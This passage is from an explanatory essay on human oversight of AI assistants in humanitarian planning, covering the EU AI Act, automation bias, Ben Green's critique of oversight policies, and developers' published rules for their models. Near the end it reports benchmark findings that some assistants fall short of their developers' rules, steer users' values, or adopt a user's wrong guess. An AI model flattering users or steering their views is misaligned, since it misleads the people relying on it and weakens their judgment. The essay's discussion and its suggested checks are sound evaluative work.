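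Article 14 probably won't apply to the camp negotiation even then. Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, covers tools that help judges research facts and law, and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, so software for arbitrators might qualify. Negotiating access with a militia commander isn't on the list. The classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because a planner uses it for a difficult case. A system that decided which refugees were eligible for public assistance would be more likely to qualify, at least if a public authority ran it or had someone run it on its behalf.

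Another provision does apply to ordinary assistants, provided the organisation falls under the Act, for example because it is based in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 4, which requires organisations using any AI system to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Failure training would be a sensible way to comply, though an hour of slides might also be enough.

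Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a weak defence against automation bias. All the students in the life-support experiments knew that the aid could be wrong. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts most of the responsibility on providers, although the design of the system and the context of its use also cause the bias. A provider doesn't set the planner's deadlines, and a regulator would find it very hard to prove that somebody had stopped being aware.

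### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys about 40 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off, and the vendor can blame the same official when something goes wrong.

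Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply to Green is that a flawed overseer can still be better than none. In the meal-planning experiment, people who had to think before accepting advice still did badly when the AI was wrong, but they rejected some of its mistakes. A legal right to overrule a system also gives an official some protection against a manager who wants it followed. Green's argument is compatible with keeping that right, because he objects to treating the official's presence as proof of safety. The research on automation bias supports him on that. His own remedy is unproven, and public review may be no better than individual review at spotting a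 bad system.

An aid organisation could adopt the evidence part of his proposal without waiting for a law. Before telling donors that a human checks every AI-assisted plan, it could plant errors in a few dozen closed cases across its teams. If planners caught only 20% of them, that claim would be misleading, and the organisation would have to improve the checking or use the assistant for fewer tasks. Donors and refugees would learn more from a published catch rate than from a statement that humans remain in control.

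### What AI developers say their assistants should do

Developers also write rules relevant to users' dependence on AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It tells models not to flatter users or change the facts they report according to how someone phrases a question. The October 2025 version also discourages emotional reliance on the assistant.

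OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow instructions within set limits, partly because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A planner exercises that kind of autonomy by asking for a finished plan and getting one, but respecting that choice can weaken the planner's ability to make plans unaided.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models addresses this more directly. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code needn't be taught to write it unless they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Claude is also meant to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. For a negotiation team, this suggests stating in the assistant's standing instructions that planners need to keep their analytical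 skills, because the assistant can't be relied on to infer this.

Independent tests show that AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. In the 2025 paper *SpecEval*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers, each against its own developer's rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used the developers' models as judges, which might have missed failures if they shared the tested model's blind spots.

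*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, measured behaviour closer to the planner's problem, including whether assistants encouraged learning and left important decisions to the user, but it didn't test compliance. The assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding attempts to influence users' values. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study measured whether people reasoned better afterwards.

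Whenever its assistant changes, a team can test it on a closed case in which the counterpart's motive later became clear. The team asks about that motive in two separate conversations, once neutrally and once with a wrong guess included as the planner's own opinion. If the assistant adopts the wrong guess, planners know to keep their guesses out of their questions. One case proves little about the model in general, but the test takes less than an hour, and the team can repeat it with other closed cases.
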